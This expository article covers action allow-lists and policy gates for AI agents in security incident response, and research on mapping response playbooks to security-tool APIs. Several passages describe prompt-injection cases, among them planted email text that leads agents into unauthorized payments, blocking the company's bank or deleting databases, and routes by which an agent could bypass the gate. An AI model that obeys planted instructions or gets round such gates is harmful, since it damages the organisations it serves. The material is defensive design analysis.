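# Action allow-lists for AI agents on enterprise systems, and the problem of turning incident response plans into API calls

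## Agents, response plans and the catalogue check

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and other software carries out the decision. Organizations connect agents to systems such as email, user accounts, laptops, firewalls and customer records. A connected agent can disable an account or cut a computer off from the network, and it can do either by mistake. One safeguard is an action allow-list, or action catalogue, which lists the types of action the agent may execute. If the agent requests anything else, software refuses the request.

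Developers have taken the idea furthest in security incident response, the work of stopping an attack on an organization's computers. The main attraction is speed. In *Agentra*, Patel, Mitra and colleagues (2026) cite a figure from the security company CrowdStrike that criminal intruders in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to spread from the first machine they broke into. People working through a written plan may well be slower. But the actions that stop an intruder also stop ordinary work. In May 2026, six cyber agencies from five countries advised organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks (Australian Signals Directorate, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026). Disconnecting a finance department's computers does not fit that description, so anyone who gives an agent the job is going beyond the advice and needs a firm limit on what the agent can do.

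### From the model's request to the executed call

A language model produces text and cannot log in to anything. To let it act, a developer describes some tools to it, giving each tool's name and arguments. The model can then answer with a structured request instead of prose, for example `isolate_host(host = laptop-17)`. Here `isolate_host` is the operation and `laptop-17` is the argument, the value that specifies which machine to isolate. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The developer's application reads the request, runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which may then make another request. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same process for OpenAI's models.

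A check fits in the middle of this exchange, when the application holds the request and nothing has happened yet. With the check in place, the sequence runs as follows:

1. The model proposes a call.
2. A policy gate, which is software outside the model, compares the call with its rules.
3. If the rules permit the call, the application sends it to the API of the system concerned. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of operations that one program offers to others.)
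4. The result, or the refusal, goes back to the model.

In *Agentao* (2026), a framework for running agents, the gate can allow a call, deny it, or ask a person.

If a rule such as "never delete anything" exists only in the model's instructions, compliance depends on the model's own reasoning. *NOMOS* (2026) aims to remove that weakness with a gate that decides in microseconds without consulting a model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, grants that training makes models propose fewer unauthorized actions. It still treats a model's choice of tool as only a proposal, because training makes good behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a hook that holds every tool call until a policy decision comes back. The hook belongs to the platform that runs the agent,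 so persuading the model to request a forbidden call does not get the call executed.

This works only if every route to the organization's systems passes through the gate, and some routes do not. Anthropic runs certain tools, including web search, on its own servers, and a call to one of these tools usually appears in the customer's application only after it has run. The customer can leave web search switched off but cannot block individual searches. An agent can also bypass the gate if it can find an administrator's password in a file and connect to a database directly.

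### The catalogue and its check

Write a call as *a*(*x*), where *a* is the type of action and *x* stands for its arguments, and let *C* be the catalogue. The basic check is then:

> execute *a* only if *a* ∈ *C*

The symbol ∈ means "is in". The sample code in OpenAI's guide contains this kind of check. If the model requests `get_weather` or `send_email`, a routine runs that function, and for any other name it stops with the error "Unknown function". Here *C* has two members, and the check takes a few lines of code. Agentra, the incident response system that Patel and colleagues designed, applies the same test as one of its last steps before execution.

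*x* does not appear in the rule. OpenAI's sample routine takes the email's recipient and text from the model's request and passes both to `send_email` unchanged. The routine is only a demonstration, and a production system can add checks on arguments, but those are separate rules because membership in *C* covers only the type of action.

A deny-list, by contrast, names the forbidden actions and allows everything else. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes allow-listing as a policy of "default deny all or allow by exception". NIST defines a blocklist as a documented list of specific elements that a policy decision blocks. According to a terminology guide from CodePath, NIST's standard set of security controls includes both approaches for software on a computer, under the names "allow-by-exception" and "deny-by-exception".

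Allow-lists and deny-lists differ in how they treat actions that nobody considered. Suppose a vendor updates its device-management product with a new operation, `wipe_host`, which erases a machine. With an allow-list, the agent cannot use the operation until somebody adds it, whereas with a deny-list the agent can use it immediately, until somebody notices and blocks it. Allow-lists therefore tend to fail by refusing useful work, which is discovered quickly because people complain, while deny-lists fail by allowing harmful actions.

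The six agencies recommend both an approved allow-list of tools and versions, which the organization regularly verifies, and deny-lists among the hard constraints. If a strict allow-list already limits the action types, a deny-list of action types adds little, except protection when someone carelessly adds an action to the allow-list. A deny-list is more useful for things the catalogue does not cover, such as the few servers that no agent may ever isolate.

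Whether a catalogue restricts anything in practice depends on three details, the first of which is what an empty list means. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a tool for testing agents written in Java, applies no allow-list restriction when the list is empty. That may be a sensible convention for tests, but an operator who relied on clearing a live agent's list to freeze it would instead remove the allow-list restriction.

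The agencies warn that incomplete or outdated allow lists may give agents access beyond their intended privilege. If a system refuses every action that isn't listed, a missing entry can only block an action, so the danger must come from software that permits unlisted actions or from old entries that nobody has removed.

A catalogue doesn't restrict an agent much unless each entry does one narrow thing. OpenAI's guide has another example tool, `code_exec`, with the description "Executes arbitrary Python code." A catalogue whose only entry is `code_exec` permits whatever a Python program can reach from that machine, so the check *a* ∈ *C* would still work but would restrict almost nothing.

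### Response plans and the people who carry them out

In most large organizations, a security operations centre (SOC) monitors the computer systems for signs of attack and responds to them. The SOC may be a team of employees or an outside contractor. Its staff respond to each incident by following an incident response plan (IRP), which *APIRO* (Sworna, Islam and Babar, 2022) defines as the sequence of activities that the security team and its tools execute in response. People carry out some of these steps, such as making a decision or phoning someone.

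A playbook is a reusable procedure for one kind of incident, such as phishing or ransomware. Official guidance is still written for human readers. In NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) write that playbooks give "actionable steps or tasks for people to perform". They also describe the many people a response involves besides the technicians. Senior managers may reserve the decision to shut down a critical service, lawyers may need to give advice, and the owners of the affected systems need updates.

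Security teams were automating incident response well before language models. A SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform runs playbooks by calling other security products. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) lists quarantining a system, blocking network traffic and revoking credentials as typical automated responses, and warns that a badly configured platform can mistake normal behaviour for an attack and isolate people who are doing their jobs. An AI agent differs from a SOAR platform in that it chooses the steps during the incident, from whatever it has read, instead of following a playbook fixed in advance.

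A security agent has to read phishing emails, log entries and suspicious files, some of which an attacker wrote. Prompt injection is text that someone places in such material so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners mention phishing emails that cause an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, and the payment service receives valid credentials and executes the transfer. The service can verify who is calling, but it can't tell that the request came from a stranger's email.

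### One phished employee and four actions

Consider an employee in a finance department who has typed a password into a fake login page. The attacker now has the account, and malware from the same email is running on the employee's laptop. The SOC has a written plan for this with four steps: contain the affected machine, secure the account, block the attacker's domain and inform the manager. It also has an agent whose catalogue is

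> *C* = {`isolate_host`, `reset_user`, `block_domain`, `create_ticket`}

To carry out the plan, the agent has to turn each step into a call.

| Step in the written plan | Nearest call in the catalogue | What is still unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the affected machine | `isolate_host(host = laptop-17)` | The plan names no machine, so the agent must work out which one it is |
| Secure the account | `reset_user(user = d.moreau)` | A new password may not end sessions that the attacker already has open |
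| Block the attacker's domain | `block_domain(domain = invoice-check.example)` | The agent must take the right domain from the evidence |
| Inform the manager | `create_ticket(text = ...)` | A ticket joins a queue that the manager may never open |

Three of the steps have a reasonable counterpart, though "secure" may call for more than a reset. The fourth has none, since a ticket is a record for the IT department. A manager who hears nothing may approve a payment request from the stolen account that afternoon. Finding the right tool, operation and arguments for each step is the IRP-to-API mapping problem, which Sworna and colleagues worked on before agents of this kind existed. The catalogue check does not solve this problem, because it only refuses calls that are off the list and does not find the call the plan needs.

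A plan can fit the catalogue completely and still lead to unsafe calls. Suppose the agent misreads a log and sends `isolate_host(host = payroll-server)` on the day salaries go out. Or suppose the phishing email contains a planted line saying that the attack came from the domain of the company's own bank, and the agent blocks that domain. Both calls name a listed action, so both pass the check. *ToolFence* (2026) likewise points out that if an allow-list records only that a `send_money` tool is allowed, the model can still supply any recipient. Preventing such calls requires checking their arguments, and often what happened earlier in the incident.

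Safety without fit is just as easy to achieve. If `create_ticket` is the only action left in *C*, the agent can do hardly any damage, but it also cannot contain the laptop.

The two aims conflict. The obvious way to fix the fourth step is to add `send_email` to the catalogue so that the agent can write to the manager. But the agent could then write to anyone, including the attacker, and a line of planted text might get it to send out details of the investigation. Each new entry lets the agent carry out more plans, but also gives it more ways to do harm if it is mistaken or manipulated.

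The catalogue blocks actions it does not list, even when the model has been deceived. Suppose the phishing email also claims that the malware has infected the finance database and tells the model to delete it. If the model follows this instruction and requests `delete_database(name = finance)`, the gate refuses because *C* contains no delete action. The agencies describe a comparable case in which an organization gives a patching agent broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks the agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow both. If a catalogue had listed `install_patch` and no action that deletes or edits files, the agent could still have installed the patch, but its attempt to change the logs would have been refused.

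The four-item catalogue also lets the SOC work out the worst case before switching the agent on. As long as the agent cannot bypass the gate, the most it can do is isolate every computer, reset every account, block every domain and overwhelm the IT department with tickets. This would cause serious disruption and the loss of some unsaved work, but the finance records would remain, and staff could reconnect the computers, restore the accounts and unblock the domains.

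## What playbooks written for people leave out

An experienced analyst could carry out the four-step plan for the phished employee without asking many questions. The analyst knows which product isolates laptops, where to look up who uses which machine, and who manages the finance team. The plan leaves out all of this information, and an agent needs it to carry out the steps. Real playbooks are often no more explicit. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) describes most of those in use as unstructured or semi-structured documents, typically narrative text in Word files, PDFs and internal wikis. According to *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026), playbooks often prescribe vague actions that nobody can execute directly.

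### Twenty-four playbooks and three judges

Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2022), in *How Ready is Your Ready?*, tested how well security staff write playbooks and how well those playbooks work. They recruited twelve employees of two organizations that had never used playbooks. One organization defends networks with 600 user accounts, and the other develops secure software. The participants averaged 10.6 years of security experience.

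Each participant wrote two playbooks for their own organization, using a different design framework for each. One playbook covered a brute-force attack, in which somebody guesses passwords until one works, and the other covered an intruder who logs in with a valid password. One framework, NIST's 2012 incident handling guide, produces a text arranged by phases of the response. The other, Integrated Adaptive Cyber Defense (IACD), which US government agencies developed with a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, produces a flowchart that marks the steps to automate.

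Three outside experts, all senior security managers, then judged the playbooks and found several recurring faults. They considered six of the 12 IACD playbooks and five of the 12 NIST playbooks too thin to use in a real incident. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how likely each playbook was to deal adequately with its attack. The averages were 2.71 for IACD and 3.0 for NIST.

| Fault | IACD playbooks | NIST playbooks | Example |
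|---|---|---|---|
| Missing "implied" tasks | 4 | 3 | No check for a harmless cause of the alert |
| Imprecise instructions | 3 | 4 | Commands go out to workstations before anyone checks that the necessary software is running |
| No person in the decision | 2 | 2 | The system disables accounts automatically and may lock out the administrators |
| Missing communications | The 6 lowest-scoring | The 6 lowest-scoring | No name or phone number for the person to inform |

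The experts also criticized playbooks that put every task in sequence when people and software could have worked in parallel. One playbook lacked detail and was also wrong, because its order of steps could make a responder miss information needed later.

The tasks that a playbook implies but doesn't state matter most for an agent. One playbook relied on a decoy account that no employee uses, so that any login to it sets off an alert. But administrators occasionally log in to keep the account from expiring, and the playbook had no step to check for this. A colleague might remember the routine login, but an agent that followed the playbook literally would treat the administrator as an intruder. If the catalogue listed `reset_user`, the agent could then reset the administrator's account.

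Participants spent an average of 33 minutes on these playbooks with IACD and 42 with NIST, after a half-hour introduction to each, and they had to plan around technology that their employers had not yet installed. They would probably have done better with more time, but both attacks were familiar, which should have made the task easier than usual.

### Three exercises without warning

The organization that defends networks then adopted two of the highest-scoring playbooks. Its most experienced defender set up the alerts they called for, but found both playbooks too abstract to use directly and wrote notes expanding each step. Over the next three months, a trusted insider staged three attacks without telling the staff. Five employees took part in this phase. Stevens and colleagues counted a response as successful if it took less than 140 minutes, the time many intruders needed to spread, according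 to a 2019 CrowdStrike report.

In the first exercise, a brute-force attack, two veterans noticed the alert after 10 and 12 minutes. Within an hour of noticing it, they had found the machine responsible and the person using it. A junior technician took 14 days to notice the attack, although the alert had appeared on the technician's dashboard at least 19 times. In the second exercise, which used a stolen password, one veteran dealt with the attack in 65 minutes. The junior technician had not recognized it after 11 days, when the researchers stopped waiting.

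The veterans mostly credited their own experience. One said that at a certain point "looking at the playbook just slowed me down". The other had written the brute-force playbook himself but still had to search the web for the commands.

The staff then rewrote both playbooks, adding click-by-click instructions, exact commands, a table of contents, and sheets listing what to report to whom at each step. The organization also encouraged junior staff to ask senior colleagues for help. In the third exercise, which again involved a stolen password, the same junior technician noticed the attack after 3 minutes and finished in 90. A colleague who had joined two weeks earlier noticed it after 5 minutes and finished in 104.

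That is a large improvement, but it comes from only two people, one of whom had already failed at the same kind of attack. The playbooks, training and mentoring all changed together, so nobody can tell how much the added detail contributed. Speed is also a problem, since even 65 minutes is more than twice CrowdStrike's 29-minute average for 2025.

A language model has some of the veterans' advantages, and can probably write the log query that one of them had to search for. But it lacks knowledge of the particular organization, such as the routine login to the decoy account. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners between January 2025 and April 2026 and heard this complaint about language models, along with doubts about their technical depth. The practitioners blamed the models less than their own SOCs' lack of readiness.

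### What shared playbooks contain

Two organizations cannot represent the rest. *Do You Play It by the Books?* (Schlette, Empl and colleagues, 2024) covers a much wider sample of 1,221 playbooks from 14 sources, most of them vendors of SOAR platforms. It also includes a survey of 147 people and interviews with nine security professionals. Schlette's *Collaborative Security with Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023) reprints the study's manuscript.

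The researchers used software to break each step into an actuator (who or what acts), an action (what it does) and an artifact (the object it acts on). For example, a firewall blocks an IP address. Automatic grouping failed because the data were so untidy, so the researchers labelled 370 distinct actions by hand. The median playbook had 10 steps. Of the 16,821 steps, 31% controlled the flow of the playbook, such as by branching or looping, 27% investigated something, 22% extracted or reformatted data, and 14% handled tickets and messages. Only 5.5% were countermeasures such as blocking a domain or resetting a user.

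In a playbook built for software, the action that stops the attacker is a small part. Most of the other steps are for finding the right target, passing data between tools or deciding what to do next. An instruction such as "block the attacker's domain" leaves those steps to the reader.

On average, 97% of the steps in these playbooks were automated, but most of the collection came from companies that sell automation, so this figure doesn't show that people's playbooks are nearly ready for machines. In the survey, 77% of respondents who answered the question had playbooks in text form and 39% had them as code. More of them used playbooks for documentation (80%) than for automation (53%).

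Playbooks also depend heavily on the organization. Respondents reported an average of 10.2 steps for a malware playbook, with a standard deviation of 7.9. About 40% used playbooks from outside their organization, and all of those respondents had modified them. The interviews help explain why. At one company, only incident handlers in the United States may work on incidents that affect US military contracts. At another, business units or contractors run the infrastructure and the security team only advises them, so that team's agent might have no system to call.

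The two studies differ on the remedy. Stevens and colleagues recommend putting detailed instructions into playbooks. Schlette and colleagues found that most organizations deliberately keep their playbooks abstract, for flexibility and reuse, and put the technical detail in a separate layer tied to their tools. Either arrangement could work for an agent if the detail exists and is current. But separate layers must be kept consistent, and Akbari Gurabi, Nitz and colleagues (2024) warn in *Requirements for Playbook-Assisted Cyber Incident Response, Reporting and Automation* that staff who are short of time may update only the executable version.

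Research on IT operations gives more detail about what people leave out. In *StepFly*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 92 guides that Microsoft engineers use to diagnose faults in online services, with two annotators reviewing each guide line by line. Of the problems they found, 37% concerned clarity, most often a missing description of the action or a condition the reader could not measure. Another 27% were faults in database queries, such as a fixed time range left over from an earlier incident, and 20% concerned data, typically an input whose source the guide did not give. Unclear or wrong next steps made up 5%, and the rest concerned presentation.

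Mao and colleagues concluded that most of the guides were not ready for automation, even though they had chosen guides that rely only on common data sources. Their agent, using GPT-4.1, later completed about 94% of its test runs, but experienced engineers had first revised the guides it followed.

### The four steps, field by field

One of the Splunk playbooks that Schlette reproduces has a step that checks the reputation of a web address, and it shows the detail software needs in place of a written sentence. The entry specifies the app (VirusTotal, version 1.2.40), the action, one required argument (a URL in text form) and the fields that come back. A containment action needs all this and more, because it can do damage. The plan for the phished employee leaves open at least the following.

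| Missing information | Contain the affected machine | Secure the account | Block the attacker's domain | Inform the manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Security software on the laptop, or the network switch | Company directory, or a cloud login service | DNS filter, web proxy or firewall | Telephone |
| Operation | Isolate the laptop, or only stop the malware | Reset the password, end open sessions or disable the account | Block one domain, or its subdomains too | Speak to the manager, or leave a message |
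| Target identifier | The tool's own ID for laptop-17 | The account name, d.moreau | The exact domain, invoice-check.example | The manager's name and number |
| Preconditions | The laptop is online and runs the security software | No automated process depends on the account | No legitimate service uses the domain | The SOC has confirmed the attack |
| Order | Before the password reset, or the malware may capture the new password | After isolation | At any point | Before the manager next approves a payment |
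| On failure | Retry, or send someone to unplug it | Disable the account instead | Try another filter | Call the deputy |
| Who may approve | The SOC for a laptop, the owner for a server | The SOC, or a senior manager for an executive's account | The owner of any service that the block would stop | The incident lead, if few people may know |

**Lookup.** Software can fill some of these gaps from existing records. An inventory links d.moreau to laptop-17, and the staff directory lists the manager's name and number. Such lookups are laborious by hand. In one guide that Mao and colleagues studied, the first step is a 51-line database query into which the engineer has to copy 11 values from the incident report. Akbari Gurabi and colleagues built a playbook tool that does this kind of copying with variables, which take their values from the open case or the results of earlier steps. Researchers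 have also automated much of the search for the right tool and operation.

If d.moreau changed laptops last week and nobody updated the inventory, a lookup gives the agent a valid identifier for somebody else's machine. Each lookup is also an API call, so it needs its own entry in the catalogue. The four-item catalogue has no entry such as `find_device(user = d.moreau)`, so unless the alert already identifies the machine, the agent cannot find out which one to isolate, even though it is able to isolate any of them. Adding read-only entries is safer than adding containment actions, although they let the agent see more of the organization's data.

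**Judgement.** Other gaps remain even when every record is correct. In the exercises that Stevens and colleagues ran, the attacks came from a range of network addresses that also provided legitimate services, and blocking the range would have cut off critical ones. Software can identify those services, but someone who answers for the consequences should decide whether stopping the attack is worth losing them. The phished employee's case would need the same decision if the fake login page were on a file-sharing site that the finance department uses all day. One of the expert judges insisted that a human decide whenever critical services or accounts are at stake.

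Organizations can make some of these decisions in advance. One professional whom Schlette and colleagues interviewed said that the legal department pre-approves playbooks and actions. A SOC could likewise decide that its agent may isolate any employee's laptop but must ask before isolating a server, which turns a judgement made during the incident into a condition that software can check. This works for situations that somebody foresaw, but another interviewee said that staff sometimes have to act without explicit permission, which seems hard to write into a policy gate. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) argues that automated workflows have to keep alert classification, approval and execution separate, because selecting a playbook does not make its action safe.

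The last step of the plan is a conversation, and there is no API for that. CACAO, a standard format for machine-readable playbooks, allows such steps because a command can be an instruction to a person. One of Schlette's examples combines disconnecting the machine from the network, which an API can often do, with calling the SOC's on-call person, which a person has to do. In the tool from Akbari Gurabi and colleagues, a manual command interrupts the workflow until a user confirms it. The step stays in the plan, but somebody has to be awake to carry it out, and the SOC must decide whether the agent may continue with the other steps in the meantime.

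Software could email the manager, but the attacker may be reading d.moreau's mailbox and could see the reply. It could also place an automated call, but a recorded message cannot answer questions. In the first exercise, a supervisor sent back three of the junior technician's reports because they lacked detail, which is easier to add in conversation.

Stevens and colleagues recommend that playbooks state the intent of each task, which would help here. If the step read "inform the manager so that nobody approves payments requested from this account", a reader could see that putting a hold on those payments in the finance system would also achieve the goal. That system may well have an API, but the finance department would have to agree to let a security agent stop payments.

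## Matching plan steps to security-tool APIs: APIRO and IRP2API

The tool and the operation may be the easiest missing details to add to a written step, since vendors publish lists of what their products can do, but those lists are long. In this line of research, "an API" usually means a single operation, such as one command or one web request. Sworna and colleagues counted 398 APIs for MISP, a platform through which organizations share information about malware, and 272 for Limacharlie, which monitors and controls an organization's computers. *Security Tools' API Recommendation Using Machine Learning* (Sworna, Sreekumar and colleagues, 2023) cites a figure of 76 security tools for the average organization. The seven tools in that study had an average of 246 operations each, and at that rate 76 tools would have nearly 19,000.

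The documentation also comes in many forms. Limacharlie describes its web interface in a JSON file, a format meant for software, and its Python library on ordinary web pages. The manual for Snort, which inspects network traffic, is running text in which one paragraph may explain two commands. Descriptions are short, averaging 8.8 words for Limacharlie and 13.8 for MISP, so a search for the words in a plan can easily miss the right entry. For example, a plan may tell staff to "isolate" a computer when the vendor's word is "quarantine". Asking other users is slow. On the forum of Splunk, a product for searching logs, Sworna and colleagues found that answers took 1.5 to 16 hours and that about 1,225 questions had no answer.

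*Automated Interpretation and Integration of Security Tools Using Semantic Knowledge*, by Islam, Babar and Nepal, had already proposed software that selects and connects security tools. The software relied on a structured description of what each tool can do, and people had to extract the operations from the documentation by hand. APIRO, which Sworna and colleagues published in 2022, automated most of that extraction and the search that follows it.

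### A threat-hunting plan with its commands

Sworna and colleagues illustrated what they wanted to automate by pairing each task in a threat-hunting plan from the security company Rapid7 with an operation that carries it out. Threat hunting means searching for intruders that no alert has revealed.

| Task in the plan | Tool | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Download all malware samples | MISP | A web request to `/attributes/downloadSample/` |
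| Scan the entire organization's data | Limacharlie | `scanEntireOrg()` |
| Get information about the malicious file | Limacharlie | `file_info` |
| Delete the malicious file from the endpoint | Limacharlie | `file_del` |
| Drop the malicious network packets | Snort | `config enable_ipopt_drops` |
| Add a false-positive rule | Limacharlie | `add_fp()` |

The fourth row shows a match that works. The plan step is a deletion, and `file_del` deletes a file. But the command needs the file's location as an argument, and it goes to a sensor, the program that Limacharlie runs on each computer. The plan doesn't specify the location or the computer, so somebody has to supply both.

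Other matches look right but may do something else. Judging by its name, the Snort setting in the fifth row concerns IP options, a small part of a packet's header, so most malicious packets would probably get past it. Sworna, Sreekumar and colleagues give a similar table for a malware plan. It matches "isolate endpoint" to `quarantine_host` in Zeek, a network monitor, which seems sound. But it matches "delete malicious file" to `delete/manager/files` in Wazuh, another monitoring product, and that path appears to refer to files on Wazuh's central server, the manager, instead of the infected computer. It also matches a step for blocking both IP addresses and URLs to `drop_address`, which, judging by its name, covers only the IP addresses. Researchers who know these tools chose the matches at leisure to illustrate a paper, and somebody in the middle of an incident would have less time to notice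 such differences.

### How APIRO finds an operation

APIRO is a search engine for a person who is writing or updating a playbook. It dates from before language-model agents, and it does not run anything. The user types a question such as "How do I add False Positive rule?" and gets back a short ranked list of operations. (A false-positive rule tells a security product to stop raising alerts about something harmless.)

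The list comes from documentation that APIRO collected beforehand. Small programs called adapters each read one format and extract the tool's name, the operation, its description, its parameters and what it returns. In Limacharlie's JSON file, for example, an adapter finds the operation `post /fp/{oid}` with the description "Add a new false positive rule to the organization". Snort's manual was too irregular for an adapter, so the researchers collected its commands by hand from the first 41 of 269 pages. They collected 815 operations in total from the three tools.

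Some operations of the same tool have identical descriptions. Limacharlie, for example, describes both `addUser(email)` and `addUserPermission(email, permission)` as adding a user to an organization. APIRO merges such operations into a cluster and returns the whole cluster as one answer. This turned 199 operations into 44 clusters and left 660 distinct descriptions.

One short sentence per operation is very little training data for a learning system, so the researchers generated variations automatically, a method called text augmentation. They applied 36 techniques, such as replacing words with synonyms, deleting words, shuffling them or introducing spelling mistakes. Including the 660 originals, this produced 24,420 descriptions, or 37 versions of each original.

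Many of the variations were nonsense. One technique expanded "PID file", a file that records which process is running, into "pelvic inflammatory disease". Others turned "log" into "logarithm" and "galaxy", a MISP term for a group of related information, into "mega star". The researchers listed technical words that the software must not change, which prevented such mistakes. Two of the researchers also judged a sample of 555 descriptions and dropped 17 of the 36 techniques because the results too often lost the original meaning. The system they tested therefore used at most about 13,200 descriptions, far fewer than 24,420.

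Next, APIRO uses fastText to convert each word into a list of 300 numbers, called a word embedding. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. FastText also takes account of fragments within words, so if a user types "listify", which is not in the documentation, its numbers are close to those for "listing". A misspelt word also usually gets numbers close to those for the correct spelling.

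A convolutional neural network then makes the choice by sliding 300 filters along the query. Each filter covers three, four or five neighbouring words and is trained to respond strongly to certain phrases, which might include "add false positive". The network keeps each filter's strongest response and uses these 300 values to calculate a probability for every operation or cluster. APIRO shows the user the most probable ones, with their descriptions and parameters.

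### A test made of reworded descriptions

Sworna and colleagues measured the results in two main ways. Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of queries for which the first suggestion is correct, and top-3 accuracy is the percentage with a correct answer anywhere in the first three. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) gives partial credit for a correct answer lower down:

> MRR = (1 / |*Q*|) × Σ 1 / rank(*q*)

Here |*Q*| is the number of queries, and the sum runs over every query *q*. A query scores 1 if its correct answer is first in the list, ½ if it is second, ⅓ if it is third, and 0 if it is missing. If the correct answer is first for one query, second for another and missing for a third, the MRR is (1 + ½ + 0) / 3 = 0.5.

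APIRO reached a top-1 accuracy of 91.9% and an MRR of 0.94, compared with 72.4% and 0.76 for the baseline. The baseline was an established method for finding operations in Java, which compares the words of a query with those of each description and gives rare words more weight. APIRO answered 2,608 queries in 2.9 seconds, while the baseline took almost 40 minutes.

These are good results for a person choosing from a list. In a further test by type of query, the correct answer was among the first three at least 97.5% of the time for every type. Top-1 accuracy ranged from 88.5% for queries with missing words to 97.4% for queries with words in the wrong order.

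The scores are weaker evidence of how APIRO would handle real response plans, because all the test queries came from the same rewording process as the training data. The researchers shuffled the reworded descriptions and set aside a fifth of them for the test, so the network had normally seen other versions of the same sentence. In the test by query type, they held back everything that one technique had produced, but the network still learned from the original description and from the other techniques' versions. No query came from SOC staff or a response plan. The 91.9% therefore measures how well APIRO recognizes a vendor's sentence after it has been reworded. APIRO would probably do worse on a step like "Secure the account", which is not a reworded version of any vendor's sentence.

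The comparison also favoured APIRO somewhat, since the baseline had only the original descriptions. Clustering made the task easier too, because a correct answer can be a cluster of up to nine operations, from which the user still has to choose. Clustering improved top-1 accuracy by 19.2%, which implies a score of about 77% without it.

The automatic scoring can mark a sensible answer as wrong. Limacharlie has one operation that removes a YARA rule, a pattern for recognizing malware, and another that removes a source of such rules. For the test query "How to remove yara rule?", only the operation that removes a source counts as correct, because the query represents a description with the word "source" missing. Someone who typed that question would presumably want to remove the rule.

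In other cases, APIRO was clearly wrong. For the query "How can I insert fp rule?", it ranked a rule for file integrity monitoring first and the false-positive rule fifth, because it had never learned the abbreviation "fp". SOC staff use abbreviations constantly, so this weakness matters more in practice than it did in the test scores. A query that mentions only a "warninglist" is also ambiguous, because MISP has one operation to enable such a list and another to disable it, and choosing the wrong one would do the opposite of what the user wanted.

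APIRO also has no way to indicate that no operation fits. The network divides probability among the operations it covers, and APIRO lists the most probable ones even if they fit poorly. For "inform the manager", a likely suggestion is MISP's `contact_event_reporter`, which sends a message to whoever reported an event. A developer could suppress suggestions below a minimum probability, but every test query had a correct answer, so the test results don't show how well that would work.

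### The same result from a simpler method

In 2023 Sworna, Sreekumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven tools and 1,722 operations. They compared the neural network with five older machine-learning methods to see whether it was worth using. The best of the five was logistic regression, which gives each word, and each fragment of two to four characters, a weight for every operation. To answer a query, it adds up the weights of the query's words and fragments for each operation and picks the operation with the highest total.

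| | Logistic regression | APIRO |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 94.86% | 94.50% |
| MRR | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Processor time (core hours) | 0.74 | 18.11 |
| Size of the model (GB) | 0.12 | 5.10 |

The difference in accuracy is too small to matter, but APIRO used about 24 times as much processor time and took almost four times as long to train. The extra processing and training time matter to a SOC because it has to retrain the system whenever it buys a new product or a vendor adds operations.

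The near tie suggests that the original system's performance probably came more from the automatic rewording of descriptions than from the network. Logistic regression ignores word order and has no embeddings that link "insert" with "add", so it can learn that they mean much the same only from the reworded descriptions. APIRO's high score on shuffled queries fits this explanation, because a system that mainly recognizes vocabulary loses little accuracy when the words are reordered. Recognizing vocabulary is enough to distinguish one vendor description from another, but not to interpret a plan that uses "contain" or "secure" without naming an object or a method.

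### IRP2API and the whole plan

Both of these systems answer one question at a time, so the user has to write a query for each step of the plan. *IRP2API* (Sworna, Babar and Sreekumar, 2023), presented at the SANER software engineering conference, instead takes an incident response plan as input and maps its tasks to the operations of various security tools.

The matching method also changed. *Leveraging NLP for supporting automated security incident response* (Sworna, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, describes the new method as unsupervised and built on pre-trained embeddings. APIRO learned from descriptions paired with the correct operations, but an unsupervised method does not need such pairs. It typically uses a model that has already learned the meanings of words from other text to convert each plan step and each description into numbers, then matches those that are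 most alike. The SOC therefore does not have to label data by hand. A new product should also be easier to add, because the software needs only the product's descriptions.

*IC-SECURE* (Kremer, Wudali and colleagues, 2023) reports that the plans came from Cortex, a commercial SOAR platform. That makes them more realistic than reworded documentation, although plans from a SOAR vendor are probably worded more like APIs than a narrative in a Word file is.

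Kremer and colleagues, who have a rival system, object that APIRO and IRP2API both behave like search engines. Each uses the text of a task to look for an operation, ignoring the alert that started the response and any earlier steps. The objection is reasonable. Suppose a plan includes the step "block the sender". After a phishing alert, this probably means adding a rule to the email filter, but after an alert about suspicious network traffic, it may mean adding one to the firewall. Software that uses only the text of the step has to return the same operation in both cases.

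Their own system, IC-SECURE, works from the context instead. As an analyst builds a playbook, it uses the details of the alert and the unfinished playbook to suggest the next step. When Kremer and colleagues tested whether it could reconstruct existing playbooks, more than 80% of its first suggestions were correct. That figure is not comparable with APIRO's, because APIRO looks for an operation that carries out a step somebody has already decided on, whereas IC-SECURE also helps to decide what the step should be. An organization whose lawyers and managers have approved a plan may not want software to choose the steps.

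Language models now do much of this matching, and Patel and colleagues present their agent, Agentra, as a solution to the same mapping problem. A wrong match is riskier with an agent, because the agent executes a match that an APIRO user would read first.

### From one correct match to a working plan

Accuracy per step gives a flattering picture of a whole plan. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a system chooses the correct operation 91.9% of the time and that its errors are independent of each other. The chance of getting every step right is then

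> 0.919⁵ ≈ 0.66 for a plan with five steps
>
> 0.919¹⁰ ≈ 0.43 for a plan with ten steps

The playbooks that Schlette and colleagues collected had a median of ten steps. At logistic regression's accuracy of 94.86% per step, only 59% of ten-step plans would be entirely right. To raise that share to 95%, a system would need an accuracy of about 99.5% per step.

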